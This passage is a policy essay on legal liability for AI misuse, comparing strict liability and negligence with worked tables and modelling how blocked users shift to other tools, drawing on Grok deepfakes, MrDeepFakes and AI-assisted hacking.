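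| Release | Frauds | Traced to the model | Developer owes under strict liability | Developer owes under negligence, if only the open release was careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | 100 | 50 | $50 million | Nothing |
| Downloadable weights | 300 | 15 | $15 million | $15 million |

Under strict liability, an open release costs the developer $35 million less than hosting, even though it does more harm. Under negligence, hosting costs less, as long as courts treat an unjustified open release as careless. The earlier suggestion that strict liability might push developers to host their models holds only if victims can trace the harm back to a downloadable model, and often they can't.

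Ramakrishnan also considers misuse so destructive that no company could pay for the damage, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three levels of safety spending. The table shows what each level would cost the developer under strict liability.

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total cost |
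|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off if the developer spent $200 million, but under strict liability the developer does best by spending $10 million. Negligence can give it a reason to spend $50 million, as Ramakrishnan argues. If a court would excuse a developer that spent that much, its total cost would be $50 million, which is less than $60 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives it a reason to spend $200 million. But if the court demanded that much, the developer would do better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy, because it values the loss it would avoid at no more than $100 million.

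For reasons like these, he concludes that AI developers need regulation in advance, with outsiders who have the power to check that the developers investigate their risks. Legislatures could also increase damages for a company that failed to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that never hired independent evaluators, but he doubts that such changes would be enough.

He raises some of the reasonable replies himself. Lawsuits can uncover evidence as well as discourage it. A plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has a reason to search a company's records, and several families suing OpenAI over suicides allege that it cut months of planned safety testing to one week. The public would probably have heard less about that without the suits. He still thinks the discouraging effect is serious, because outsiders depend on developers to learn what frontier models can do.

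Congress could also draw on the law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report the images and protects companies that do. Companies have sent tens of thousands of reports under that law. Congress could give similar protection to the threat reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Without it, expanding liability could turn each report into evidence that the company knew how criminals used its model, and the companies might publish less.

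Regulating companies in advance doesn't guarantee that they will be candid either. X has filed three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and according to Vergnolle none of them mentioned Grok. One report described child abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" and still rated its spread on X as low risk. A company that can decide which of its products to assess can leave out one that would reflect badly on it. Ramakrishnan's proposal depends on inspectors who can choose what to examine.

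### Where misusers go

Refusing a misuser does less good if he gets what he wants somewhere else. Let b be the share of abusive requests that a service blocks, and m the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool. If each user makes one request, misuse falls by

b × (1 − m)

Suppose a service receives 1,000 abusive requests and blocks 80% of them. The result depends almost entirely on how determined the users are.

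| | Casual users (m = 10%) | Determined users (m = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests blocked | 800 | 800 |
| Blocked users who succeed elsewhere | 80 | 720 |
| Harmful images still made | 280 | 920 |
| Fall in misuse | 72% | 8% |

Grok's three million images probably came mostly from people closer to the first column. Apps that undress people had existed for years, but the images spread on this scale only after the tool was built into a social network that millions already used. Someone who types a crude request because his friends are doing it may not bother to find and pay for a separate app. Liability for the large hosted services would be most effective against users like him.

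If the Wyoming woman's allegations are true, her stepfather belongs in the second column. According to the complaint she joined, he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other AI models. A man who compares tools would probably have moved to the next most permissive one if Grok had refused him. The allegation also suggests that the stricter services had already done some good by leaving him fewer options.

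Moving also affects whether a misuser gets caught. A hosted service has a record of the requests it refuses as well as those it grants, and a refused request for abuse images can be enough to prompt a report. But a determined user who knows that American services report people may never try one, and those services then have nothing to give the police.

Closing a site where people get deepfakes does not make the tools they use refuse requests. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, shut down in May 2025 after a company it relied on withdrew its service. People had used it to share videos, trade advice and pay others to make fakes. Its closure broke up that market, but the software its members used was free to download and still worked. The nearest comparison for these users is the closure of Backpage, which also scattered a market without ending it.

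Hackers show a similar pattern. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind.

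This shows that the alternatives to hosted services are good enough for many criminals to use, which raises m in the formula for any rule that covers only hosted services. It doesn't prove that safeguards drove the attackers away from those services. Open models are cheap and work well, and a hacker might choose one even if every commercial service allowed hacking. AI companies also aren't generally liable for their customers' hacking today, so liability can't have caused the rise.

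Someone who buys resold access still sends his requests to the developer's computers, but through somebody else's account. The logs may at first point to an innocent customer, as they would have in Microsoft's case, but a company that investigates further can identify the sellers and sometimes the buyers. Someone who runs an open model on his own machine sends the developer nothing, so police have to find him the way they found criminals before AI, through the money, the victim or his own mistakes.
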